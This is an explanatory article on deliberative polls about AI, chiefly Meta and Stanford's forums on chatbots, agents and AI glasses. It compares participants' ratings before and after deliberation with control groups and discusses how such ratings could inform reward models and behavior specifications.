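# Ratings before and after deliberation in deliberative polls, and their use as AI preference data

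## Deliberative polls and the two sets of ratings they produce

A deliberative poll is a survey that a representative sample of the public answers twice. Between the two rounds, or waves, participants read balanced material on the subject, discuss it in small groups and question experts. The first wave shows what people think when a pollster reaches them unprepared, and the second shows what they think after studying the subject. Governments, broadcasters and utility companies have used the method since the 1990s on subjects such as crime, energy supply and constitutional reform. Since 2023 technology companies have used it to ask how chatbots and other AI systems should behave.

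In October 2023, Meta held such a poll in four countries with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants rated statements from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), including one that AI chatbots should use a person's past conversations to offer the best experience, even if that person is not informed. American participants' average rating for this statement fell from 5.11 before deliberation to 4.15 after it (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). A company that wants its chatbot to follow public opinion has to decide which of these averages to treat as public opinion. It also needs to know how much of the drop comes from people changing their minds, because two surveys of the same people can differ for other reasons.

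### Where the method came from

According to Stanford News, the political scientist James Fishkin began exploring deliberative polling in 1988, as a fellow at a Stanford research center. He published the idea that year in *The Atlantic Monthly*, according to The Christian Science Monitor's 1995 article *New Kind of Poll Aims to Create an 'Authentic Public Voice'*. His models were ancient Athens, where citizens chosen by lot made many public decisions, and the opinion poll. George Gallup, who pioneered polling in the 1930s, had hoped that polls and the mass media together would give a whole nation something like a New England town meeting, in which citizens hear the arguments and then vote.

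Polling did not turn out that way. The main reason, according to Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell in *Considered Opinions*, is that few respondents have an informed or considered opinion on any given question. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same question two years apart. The results looked almost as if a small group gave the same answer both times and a much larger group answered at random. Converse called such near-random answers "non-attitudes". Other scholars replied that even firm opinions are hard to measure, and that some of the instability came from the questions. Luskin and colleagues think the evidence of how little most people know about policy has settled that dispute in Converse's favor. On either reading, Converse's result weakens the claim that the first answers in a deliberative poll represent public opinion. It also means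 that answers can change between the two surveys when nobody has been persuaded of anything.

Fishkin's remedy was to change the conditions under which people answer, so that a deliberative poll estimates what the public would think if it had good information and a reason to use it. When the method began, political scientists disagreed about whether this would differ from what the public already thinks, which is what an ordinary poll estimates. Some held that people use shortcuts, such as cues from a trusted party, to reach the opinions they would hold if they were well informed. Others held that individual errors cancel out across a large population. A deliberative poll tests both claims by raising the knowledge of a particular group of people and measuring whether their answers change.

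The first deliberative poll took place in Manchester in April 1994, on crime. Interviewers questioned 869 people drawn at random from the British electoral register, and 301 of them came for the weekend, attracted by a free hotel stay, £50 and the prospect of appearing on television. The share who thought prison an effective way of preventing crime fell from 57 percent at the start to 38 percent at the end, Terry Kirby reported in *The Independent*, which ran the poll with the television station Channel 4. The organizers had no randomly assigned control group, so Luskin and colleagues call the event a quasi-experiment. Later polls often added one. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab counts more than 150 deliberative polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions in *What is Deliberative Polling®?*.

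### One poll, step by step

Meta's October 2023 poll (the "2023 forum") followed the usual design, with some changes because it was held online. The American part shows how the two sets of ratings arise.

For recruitment and the first survey, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,082 adults in the United States and asked whether they would like to join a series of online discussions. 1,357 said yes. The organizers invited 968 of them to deliberate and set aside the other 389 as a control group, who would fill in both surveys without joining the discussions.

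Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, insist on random sampling at this stage, because only a random draw gives everyone the same chance of taking part. The 2023 forum met that standard less fully than Manchester did. YouGov's panels are made up of people who signed up to answer surveys, and the firm adjusts for this by weighting the answers until the sample matches the population on traits such as age, gender and education. Weighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits. Someone who joins a survey panel and then spends part of a weekend discussing chatbots may well be more curious about technology than others of the same age and education.

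The participants then received briefing material on the agenda's 38 policy proposals, with background information and arguments for and against each. A "proposal" in these polls is a single statement that people rate, such as the one about past conversations. An advisory committee checked the material, which the organizers also supplied on video. The written version ran to 50 pages, according to Democracy Technologies, an online publication that observed the event. Staff at Meta and Stanford had chosen the topics, so the participants could rate only the proposals on the list, and the ratings contain no information about other possible rules.

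The discussions took place on 28 and 29 October, in two online sessions of about three hours each. Participants met by video in groups of roughly 8 to 12. No human moderator was present. Software introduced each proposal, kept a queue of speakers, limited each turn to 45 seconds and prompted those who had stayed silent. Democracy Technologies reported substantial exchanges, but also stretches of silence when speakers did not realize they could give up the rest of their turn, and some people who kept their cameras off and never spoke. Ratings taken "after deliberation" can follow quite different amounts of deliberation from one poll to another. The weekend in Manchester had lasted about eleven working hours, in person and with trained moderators.

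Toward the end of each session, the groups wrote questions for a panel of experts, who answered them in front of all the participants. The questions are meant to be about a proposal's consequences and costs rather than plain facts. Experts disagree on these, so Fishkin and Luskin want the panel to be as balanced as the briefing. Left to themselves, people mostly read sources they agree with and talk with others like themselves. The balanced material, mixed groups and opposing experts are meant to expose each participant to the other side's arguments.

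The second survey came last and repeated the questions of the first. In the United States, 393 participants completed it, about 41 percent of those invited, along with 238 members of the control group, or 61 percent. The control group is used to detect changes unrelated to the event. If a chatbot privacy scandal had filled the news that October, it would have changed the control group's ratings too, and that change could be subtracted from the participants' change.

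The second survey collects what is called "considered judgment". In a recent book, which Bzdek quotes in *Can deliberation save democracy?*, Fishkin describes it as the outcome of weighing arguments for and against an action, which involves more than taking in facts. Fishkin and Luskin had earlier set out the conditions for a discussion to count as weighing. Participants back their arguments with reasonably accurate facts, and others respond with counterarguments. People talk and listen with respect, judge arguments on their merits regardless of who makes them, and hear every view held by a significant part of the population. These conditions all concern procedure and don't require participants to reach a particular conclusion or agree with one another.

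Participants' opinions can be considered judgments even if they don't change after a weekend of hearing objections, as Chang and colleagues stress at the start of their report. The 2023 forum included a second version of the past-conversations proposal, in which the chatbot uses old conversations and the user knows about it. American participants rated it 6.87 before deliberation and 6.96 after. That small change is as much a finding of the poll as the fall from 5.11 to 4.15 for the version in which the user isn't told.

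### How AI developers use human judgments

Developers usually bring human opinion into a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions and answer questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a second model to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the first model to produce more answers that the second model scores highly.

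The second step uses preference pairs. For each pair, a person sees one request and two candidate answers from the model, and marks the better answer. For example, a user who mentioned a nut allergy in a conversation last month asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe. Answer A leaves out nuts because of the allergy, and answer B includes walnuts. A paid annotator who knows about the allergy will probably choose A, and that choice is recorded as one training example. Developers collect many such comparisons, mostly from professional annotators.

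A reward model turns these choices into scores. It is usually a language model itself, retrained to take in a piece of text and give out a single number for its quality. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the standard assumption about how choices relate to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical method for ranking things from pairwise contests. If the two answers have scores s_A and s_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

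P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)).

Equal scores give A a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives it about a 73 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices. The reward model can then score answers that no human has seen, and those scores guide the rest of the training.

Developers also set out how their AI systems should act in documents called behavior specifications. A prominent example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026 and which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls "our public description of how we want our models to behave". The revised text has a separate section on how models should handle memories and earlier conversations, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). OpenAI therefore now has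 rules on a matter that Meta's participants debated in 2023. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully live up to the specification. Lambert adds that outsiders cannot see how such a document shapes the instructions given to annotators.

### What makes poll ratings an unusual input

When Meta announced its forum, Clegg (2023), in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*, contrasted it with ordinary user surveys, whose respondents may know little about the subject. He wrote that the principles resulting from the forum "could then help inform our systems". This is a loose commitment, and Democracy Technologies notes that Meta had not agreed in advance to any particular follow-up. Poll ratings are also hard to use in practice because they do not have the form that training methods require.

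An annotator judges a particular answer, while a poll participant judges a general proposal that covers millions of conversations. The two judgments can differ even in the same person. In the recipe example, the annotator picks the answer that draws on last month's conversation because it is safer and more useful. The same annotator might well say no if asked whether chatbots should draw on past conversations without telling anyone. The proposal is about whether users know that the chatbot keeps a record, but the two recipes don't show this, so the annotator doesn't consider it when comparing them. To use the poll, a developer has to translate the proposal into a written rule or many concrete pairs, and decide what it implies for cases the participants never discussed.

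A deliberative poll also collects two ratings from each participant on every proposal, one before deliberation and one after, whereas a preference pair normally has one verdict from each annotator. A participant's two ratings can be opposed. In the first wave, 43.7 percent of American participants favored the use of past conversations without notice and 35.7 percent opposed it. In the second wave, 34.0 percent favored it and 51.8 percent opposed it. A developer that followed the larger group would allow the practice based on the first set of ratings and forbid it based on the second.

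Whether it matters which set of ratings a developer uses depends on why the two differ. Chang and colleagues report that the fall in the American average is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.001, so it is very unlikely to have arisen by chance alone. The test does not show what caused the fall. Fishkin and Luskin acknowledge that some individual movement in deliberative polls may be the "random bouncing-around" of undeveloped opinions. The group that gave a rating also changed, because 10.4 percent of the American participants answered "don't know" in the first wave and only 3.9 percent in the second. If effects of this kind produced most of the fall, the two waves would be imprecise measurements of the same opinion, and it would matter little which one a developer used. If the reading, the arguments and the experts produced it, a developer has to choose between what people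 thought when YouGov first asked them and what they thought after a weekend's work on the question.

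## What the deliberative polls on AI asked and found

Between October 2023 and November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run six deliberative polls on AI. Meta was the sole sponsor of three and sponsored a fourth with five other companies.

| Date | Sponsor or organizer | Where | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Meta | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545 | Chatbots |
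| March 2024 | Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | Taiwan | 447 | AI and false information |
| October 2024 | Meta | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | AI agents |
| October 2025 | Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab | US, with a separate Colorado sample | 202 and 52 | Colorado's AI law |
| November 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash | India, US | 503 | AI agents |
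| November 2025 | Meta | India, US | 550 | AI glasses and other wearables |

The lab also helped bring 206 high school students to Houston in December 2025 to discuss AI and careers, according to Close Up's *NextGen Houston Impact Report* (2026). The students all came from independent schools, so their answers don't represent the public or American students in general.

The 2023 forum has an unusually detailed public record. For each country, Chang and colleagues report the average ratings of participants and the control group in both waves.

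### The design of the 2023 forum

Meta selected the four countries, which all have many Meta users. YouGov recruited a separate sample in each, so Chang and colleagues treat the event as four independent polls. The organizers aimed for 200 participants per country and got 336 in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the United States. The control groups, in the same order, had 362, 236, 272 and 238 members, 1,108 in all. Some of the report's tables use slightly different counts, such as 399 for Germany.

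The advisory committee that vetted the briefing material also supplied many of the experts for the question sessions. If the committee overlooked an argument, the experts it nominated might well have overlooked it too.

The 38 proposals came under twelve questions. Some were about which sources a chatbot should use, whose perspectives it should present, and whether it may draw on a user's past conversations or online activity. Others were about how a chatbot should behave, such as whether it should be predictable, discuss topics that offend some people, stray from its intended purpose, seem human, or respond to emotional cues. Two were about romance, either with the chatbot or with another person the user pursues with its help. The remaining question was how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a chatbot.

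Proposals under the same question often differed in only one condition, usually whether the user knows what the chatbot is doing. The table gives the average ratings, from 0 to 10, for six of these proposals before and after deliberation.

| AI chatbots should... | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 5.08 → 4.02 | 4.14 → 3.23 | 5.04 → 4.34 | 5.11 → 4.15 |
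| use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 7.95 → 8.27 | 7.60 → 7.84 | 7.32 → 8.15 | 6.98 → 7.50 |
| be as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed | 3.94 → 3.32 | 2.76 → 2.07 | 3.20 → 2.78 | 3.30 → 2.76 |
| be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 6.14 → 6.54 | 5.91 → 5.96 | 5.38 → 6.27 | 5.56 → 5.66 |
| use data such as online activity to personalize interactions | 7.01 → 6.73 | 4.04 → 3.92 | 5.74 → 5.88 | 5.18 → 5.07 |
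| limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance | 7.71 → 7.98 | 8.23 → 7.94 | 7.35 → 7.62 | 7.50 → 7.55 |

### What changed and what did not

Even before deliberating, participants in all four countries wanted users to know what a chatbot is doing, so an ordinary survey would also have found this preference. Deliberation strengthened it. In the first wave, Americans rated the use of past conversations 1.76 points higher when the user is informed than when the user is not. In the second wave, the gap was 2.81 points.

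The wording may account for part of that gap. A proposal that adds "if the user is informed" offers a safeguard without mentioning any drawback, such as more notices to read. The ratings show that people want to be told, but not how much inconvenience they would accept for it.

Other ratings hardly changed. On the use of online activity, no country's average shifted by as much as 0.3 points, yet Brazilians and Germans were almost three points apart both before and after deliberation. A developer deciding how to handle this kind of data would learn much more from a rater's country than from whether the rating came before or after deliberation.

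The average rating crossed the midpoint of 5 between the two waves in only four of 140 comparisons. These comparisons cover four countries and the 35 items, out of 36 in the report's appendix, that use the scale from 0 to 10. Three of the four crossings concern the use of past conversations without notice, in Brazil, Spain and the United States. The fourth was a small change in the United States, where support for presenting the views of a user's local organizations, whatever their human rights record, rose from 4.86 to 5.17.

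The appendix omits one general question, whether chatbots should be humanlike at all. The average for that question crossed the midpoint in three countries, rising from 4.80 to 5.57 in Spain and falling from 5.20 to 4.77 in Germany and from 5.09 to 4.91 in the United States.

The proposal about past conversations without notice is therefore an exception. On most of the others, a company that only wanted to know whether the public leaned for or against would have got the same answer before and after deliberation. The two waves would have differed more often if the company required a majority in favor before adopting a rule. For example, 42.7 percent of Americans at first agreed that a chatbot with an entertaining personality should not answer questions outside that role. After deliberation, 58.3 percent agreed, partly because fewer people answered "don't know". In Spain, support for humanlike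 chatbots when the user is informed rose from 45.9 to 61.5 percent.

Groups within each country also differed widely, which the national averages don't show. Before deliberation, Americans aged 44 and under were about 20 to 40 percentage points more favorable than older Americans to romantic relationships with chatbots and to some other uses, and deliberation narrowed these gaps only a little. Among Brazilians aged 18 to 24, support for using past conversations without notice fell by about 30 points, far more than it did nationally. This group had only about 50 people, so the figure is imprecise.

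Participants also learned about the technology. The survey asked what it means when a chatbot "hallucinates", or produces false statements as if they were true. The share of Americans who answered correctly rose from 34.0 to 49.6 percent, and the share of Germans from 39.5 to 60.0 percent. Only 24.4 percent of Americans correctly answered a question about the data used to train language models, even after deliberation. The opinions in the second wave therefore come from people who knew more than before, but many of them still lacked basic facts about how chatbots work.

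### Polls on AI agents and AI glasses

Meta's next forum, in October 2024, dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. It moved to India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The forum had 887 participants, according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, and a control group of 1,033, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). The lab again recruited each country's sample independently. The guiding questions were how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact.

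Participants rated 19 proposals. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, they supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially where users can see and control what the agent does. They also preferred agents tailored to their culture or region over standardized ones, and favored humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues.

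*Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a brief from CDDRL, the Stanford center that houses the lab, reports that participants wanted users to actively choose what an agent remembers. They preferred this form of consent to having memory on by default or having the agent ask only once. They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing an answer.

In 2023, agreement that people will feel less lonely with AI chatbots rose after deliberation in Germany, Spain and the United States, and stayed level in Brazil. In 2024, agreement with a similar statement about AI fell after deliberation. The countries, the briefing material and the technology had all changed, so the comparison can't show why the results differed, but it is a reason not to assume that deliberation moves people the same way everywhere.

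In November 2025 the lab held its first Industry-Wide Forum (the "2025 forum"), also on AI agents, with 503 participants in the United States and India. The original partners were Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, with advice from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. DoorDash and Microsoft joined later, according to the lab's *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents*.

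The Collective Intelligence Project also helped to vet the briefing material, along with another nonprofit, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from two Indian institutions. These outside reviewers were more varied than a company's own staff would have been. But here too the briefing and the expert panels involved some of the same people, since some reviewers later sat on the panels, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*.

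Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to risky uses if the agent had to protect privacy or get the user's approval before acting. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* explains that they preferred an agent that asks about a user's cultural norms to one that infers them from location or language. That preference is specific enough to write into a behavior specification, while a general preference for "cultural adaptation" would leave open whether an agent may guess.

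That month Meta and the lab also held a forum on AI glasses and other wearable devices. It had 550 participants, about 300 in the United States and 250 in India, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports detailed results for 319 American participants and also surveyed a control group. Participants could ask a chatbot about the briefing material beforehand, and 56.5 percent did.

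Support was strongest for glasses that record only when the wearer tells them to, and their rating rose from 7.95 to 8.59. The rating for glasses that decide for themselves when to record fell from 3.12 to 2.35. Glasses that choose what to capture but ask permission first barely changed, going from 5.57 to 5.61. The order of preference was the same when people were asked to imagine a future ten years away in which many people wear such glasses.

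The answers on who should make the rules are harder to interpret. After deliberation, 64.5 percent of the Americans opposed having no rules for AI glasses in public. Yet 67.9 percent wanted people to decide for themselves, based on social norms, and only 38.9 percent wanted governments to decide. Participants may have counted social norms as rules, or they may have wanted rules without trusting any of the proposed rule-makers. A developer could draw opposite conclusions from these ratings, and more deliberation would not resolve this unless the proposals were reworded. The answers were clearer for workplaces and schools, where support for letting the institution decide rose from 62.7 to 80.4 percent.

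### Polls for governments

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned a poll on how large online platforms should use AI against false information. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University helped run it on 23 March 2024, according to the lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. Recruitment differed from that of Meta's forums. The ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen people and collected 1,760 valid responses, according to its *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*.

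Recruiting people through random messages avoids relying on those who have signed up to answer surveys. But fewer than 1% of the messages got a response, so the people who replied may still have been unusual. The 447 participants met in 44 groups, 12 of which were made up of people who work in digital occupations.

Support for holding platforms responsible was high in both waves but fell slightly between them. After deliberation, 85.3 percent agreed that large platforms should bear the main responsibility for the integrity of information, a drop of 3.2 percentage points. Support for heavy fines on platforms that damage information integrity through misuse of AI fell by 4.4 points to 85.5 percent. These are the ministry's figures, reproduced on the Japanese-language page *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*. Its title correctly describes a decline in calls for platform responsibility, though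 support for each measure remained above 85 percent.

In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab consulted Americans about the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people and does not concern generative AI such as chatbots. The lab compared 202 participants from across the country with a control group of 273, and 52 from Colorado with a control group of 67, according to its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The topics included AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of those who develop and use the algorithms.

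The Colorado sample had only 52 people, so even with perfect random sampling, a result of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The proposals also concern what the law should require of companies, so they are less useful to a developer who wants to know how a chatbot should answer.

### Opinions of AI in general

Meta's forums also asked whether AI has a positive impact on people's lives. In 2023, the share of Americans who thought so rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent. It also rose in the other three countries, most in Spain, from 65.8 to 74.6 percent. In the 2024 forum it rose in all five countries, with increases ranging from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's comparison of the forums.

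The Americans who became more positive about AI in 2023 also turned against the use of past conversations without notice, which would have left a company freer to use their data. This counts against the simplest version of the suspicion that Meta, which sells AI products, runs forums that persuade people to like them. The briefing may still have slightly favored AI. Trying the products may also have had an effect, because the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5 to 71.3 percent between the two surveys.

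By November 2025 Americans had become more skeptical. Before deliberation, 38.2 percent of a new sample saw a positive impact, 11.6 points fewer than in 2023. After deliberation the share was 47.2 percent, 7.2 points below the 2023 result, although the lab's text gives the drop as 9.7 points. Part of the decline may come from differences between the samples, which contain different people. But such a large change in the pre-deliberation ratings in two years suggests that ratings taken before or after deliberation can go out of date quickly.

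### What the organizers published and what the companies did

Chang and colleagues' report gives averages and percentages for whole groups, with some comparisons by age, gender, education and use of chatbots, but not individual participants' answers. If one person moves from 8 to 3 and another from 3 to 8, the average stays the same, so outsiders cannot tell from these tables how many people changed their minds. They also cannot match a person's ratings to the arguments that person heard. The report on AI glasses includes short quotations from the discussions, but not the transcripts.

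When the lab released the 2024 results, it announced that Meta was supporting a consortium of independent researchers who would evaluate the data from its forums and publish papers on them. According to Meta's overview of the program, updated in June 2026, the company receives the survey results from before and after each forum and the main themes of the small-group discussions. The lab has published a final report and the briefing material for the Colorado poll.

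The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has also announced a second Industry-Wide Forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics. In mid-2026, the list of technology polls in its *Understanding AI Adoption* included the 2025 forum but not the second one.

Meta first responded publicly to the 2023 results in April 2024, in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*. Its governance director, Jennifer Broxmeyer, wrote that Meta's teams had been reviewing the findings because "they can help plan for future work". Her statement was no firmer than the commitment Meta had made when it announced the forum.

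Two findings in that statement do not match the report well. Broxmeyer wrote that deliberation had increased agreement with using past conversations as long as people are informed. Agreement rose in Spain and the United States but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany, and only the version that lets users delete their history gained support in all four countries. Broxmeyer also wrote that participants' perspectives had changed by as much as 20.5 percent, but that figure matches a gain in knowledge, the increase in Germans who knew what a hallucination is. The largest national shift on any proposal was 16.1 points, in American opposition to the use of past conversations without notice. A developer who relied on the statement for public input would have misread the direction and size of some changes.

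In 2025 Meta promised to disclose more about what it does with the results, and the lab planned calls to tell past participants about Meta's response. Meta's 2026 overview gives one concrete example of a product change. The company added "mute assist", a tool based on automatic speech detection, to its virtual-reality platform Horizon. Meta says a 2022 forum on bullying in the metaverse, held before the polls on chatbots and agents, played a direct role in the change. It also says the results can take time to influence decisions because the forums address long-term questions.

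The other companies' public statements are similarly general. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the 2025 forum underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which Cohere already counted among its main concerns. Confirming existing priorities may be useful to a company, but her statement is not evidence that public input changed anything.

Taiwan's ministry reported a more definite follow-up. On 17 April 2024, less than four weeks after its poll, international technology companies discussed the public's concerns and the possibility of submitting their language models to Taiwan's AI evaluation center. The ministry also linked the results to a draft anti-fraud law that would require advertising platforms to disclose deepfakes of people. The government had already proposed that draft, so the poll may have increased support for it without shaping its contents.

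In its 2026 overview, Meta does not say whether its teams rely on the ratings from before or after deliberation. It mentions informing "product and policy decisions" but not using either set to train a model.

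## How much of the change is due to deliberation

American participants' average rating for the use of past conversations without notice fell by almost one point during the 2023 forum. The drop reflects everything that changed their answers between the two surveys, including news about AI and chance variation in how people answer. The first survey may also have started them thinking about a question they had never considered, which survey researchers call panel conditioning.

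The control group was exposed to the same influences but received no briefing material and attended no sessions. Chang and colleagues write that the group's main purpose is to demonstrate that changes after deliberation result from the event. This assumes the answer, because a control group can also show that a change had other causes, as this one did on several proposals.

### Subtracting the control group's change

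The standard way to use a control group is the difference in differences:

difference in differences = (P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

P₁ and P₂ are the participants' average ratings in the first and second waves, and C₁ and C₂ are the control group's. On the American proposal about past conversations, the participants' average rating fell by 0.965 and the control group's by 0.368. Subtracting the control group's change from the participants' gives −0.965 − (−0.368), or about −0.60. By this estimate, deliberation produced about three fifths of the participants' fall.

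The same calculation gives different results in the other countries.

| Past conversations, user not informed | Participants' change | Controls' change | Difference in differences | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 | No |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| US | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 | Yes (p < 0.01) |

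In Brazil the control group became slightly more favorable, so the estimated effect of deliberation is larger than the change among participants. In Germany, subtracting the control group's change removes half of the fall in participants' ratings, and chance could explain the rest.

Participants' averages crossed the midpoint of 5 in only four cases, and the control group's average also crossed it in all but one. Three of the cases were on this proposal, in the United States, Spain and Brazil. The American controls fell from 5.14 to 4.77 and the Spanish controls from 5.07 to 4.85, while the Brazilian controls stayed on the same side of the midpoint. The fourth case was American support for presenting the views of local organizations whatever their human rights record, where controls rose from 4.65 to 5.04. A company that had only repeated its survey would have seen the three reversals outside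 Brazil without holding a forum, although participants ended further from the midpoint than controls in all three.

### Two tests and two counts

Most of the asterisks in the 2023 report come from a paired test, which checks whether the average change from participants' first rating to their second is further from zero than chance would explain. This test can show that participants' ratings changed, but not why. A separate table near the end of the report gives results from a second test, which checks whether participants' ratings changed by a different amount from the controls' ratings. The two tests give quite different numbers of significant results for the 36 ratings in each country.

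| | Participants changed (paired test) | Participants changed differently from controls |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 12 | 7 |
| Germany | 13 | 8 |
| Spain | 12 | 11 |
| US | 16 | 4 |
| Total, out of 144 | 53 | 30 |

The Spanish count for the paired test includes three changes that the report marks as significant in its main text but not in its appendix.

The United States has the most changes that pass the first test and the fewest that pass the second. One American change that fails the second test is the rise in support for barring chatbots with an entertaining personality from answering questions outside that role. Support rose by 0.58 points among participants, but it also rose by 0.30 among the controls. The report compares participants with controls only on the proposals, not on the share of people who think AI has a positive impact, so the increases in that share could have causes other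 than the forum.

Five of the 30 results in the second column have no counterpart in the first. In four of them, participants and controls moved in opposite directions, and the difference between the two changes was significant although neither change was significant on its own. The fifth comes from a large change among the controls. German participants' support for letting people use chatbots secretly in their relationships with others fell from 3.16 to 3.04, while the controls' support fell from 3.88 to 3.31. The estimated effect is therefore positive, at 0.45, and significant. That estimate is right only if the participants' support would also have fallen by more than half a point if they had not taken part.

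A significant change among participants and a non-significant change among controls do not establish that the event had an effect, because separate paired tests often give different results even when both groups change equally on average. In *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, Bland and Altman (2011) simulated 10,000 trials in which two groups of 30 people received treatments with identical effects. In 37 percent of the trials, one group's improvement was significant and the other's was not. If each paired test has an even chance of detecting the improvement, the proportion rises to 50 percent. The proposal on entertaining personalities fits this pattern, since the participants' change was significant, the controls' was not, and the direct comparison found no reliable difference.

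Failing the direct comparison does not prove that deliberation had no effect, however. The comparison has a larger margin of error because it combines the uncertainty of both groups:

standard error = √(s²/n_P + s²/n_C)

Here s is the standard deviation of individual changes, and n_P and n_C are the numbers of participants and controls. Suppose s is 3 points in both groups. With 393 American participants, the standard error of their average change is 0.15. With the 244 controls in the report's tables, the standard error of the difference in differences is 0.24. A result must be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant, so the change must be about 0.3 points in the paired test and almost 0.5 in the comparison with controls. If the true effect of deliberation were 0.4 points, the comparison with controls would fail to reach significance about six times in ten.

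Even the estimate of −0.60 for past conversations is imprecise. Its p-value of less than 0.01 implies a standard error of at most about 0.23, so the 95 percent confidence interval could be as wide as −1.05 to −0.14. The forum still gives good evidence that participants' ratings fell more than the controls' did.

Averages can also understate how much people change when some raise their ratings and others lower them. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) used individual answers from the 2023 forum. They ranked people by their rating on each question and compared the rankings in the first and second waves using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same place and falls as people change places. On 93 percent of the questions, the correlation was lower among participants than among controls, who only answered the survey twice. Participants therefore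 changed places more than controls did, probably including on many proposals where the average barely moved.

With a threshold of p < 0.05, about one test in twenty comes out significant when there is no effect. Chance alone would therefore produce about seven significant results in 144 comparisons, but the forum produced 30. Chance is a poor explanation for the whole set, though some of the individual results are probably false positives. The American results are the weakest as a group. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 36 comparisons, and would produce four or more about one time in ten if the tests were independent.

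Results that pass a stricter threshold are less likely to be false positives. Four of the 144 results have p-values below 0.001, and chance alone would be expected to produce only 0.14. The four are a fall in Brazil for past conversations without notice, two increases in Spain for the versions in which the user is informed, and an increase in Germany for relying on sources from the user's national organizations. The American fall on past conversations does not reach this threshold, but the estimated change for that proposal is negative in all four countries, which makes a false positive less likely.

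### Who came and who stayed away

The subtraction isolates the effect of the event only if, without the event, participants' ratings would have changed as much as the controls' did. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. The two groups do not have to start at the same rating, because a constant gap between them cancels out.

Goyal and colleagues say that the organizers of these polls assign people to the two groups at random, which would normally justify assuming that the groups are comparable. But that justification applies only to the groups as first drawn, which in 2023 were 3,974 people invited to deliberate and 1,502 controls. The published comparison uses only the 1,545 invitees and 1,108 controls who completed the second survey.

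| | Invitees who took part | Controls who took part | Ratings that differed between the groups before deliberation, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 31.7% | 76.7% | 3 |
| Germany | 40.0% | 81.1% | 13 |
| Spain | 44.0% | 77.7% | 2 |
| US | 40.6% | 61.2% | 1 |
| All four | 38.9% | 73.8% | 19 of 144 |

Invitees had to give up several hours of a weekend to talk with strangers on video, while controls only had to fill in another questionnaire. Everyone in both groups had said at the outset that they were interested in the discussions, so that initial expression of interest cannot explain a difference between the groups. However, a difference could arise because some invitees later failed to turn up.

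*Understanding Participant Representativeness in Deliberative Events* (Griffin, Abdel-Monem and colleagues, 2015) examines turnout at a deliberative poll on the city budget of Lincoln, Nebraska. Of 286 people invited, 102 agreed to come, and they resembled those who declined in age, sex, race and education. About half of the 102 came. Of those who attended, 35 percent were 65 or older, compared with 14 percent of the no-shows. Attendees were also more often male and better educated. They were less confident that city officials had residents' best interests in mind, scoring 2.76 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.32 for the no-shows. That comparison included only 60 people, and a second event in the city showed no such gap in trust. Still, the first result suggests that turnout can depend on people's opinions as well as their free time.

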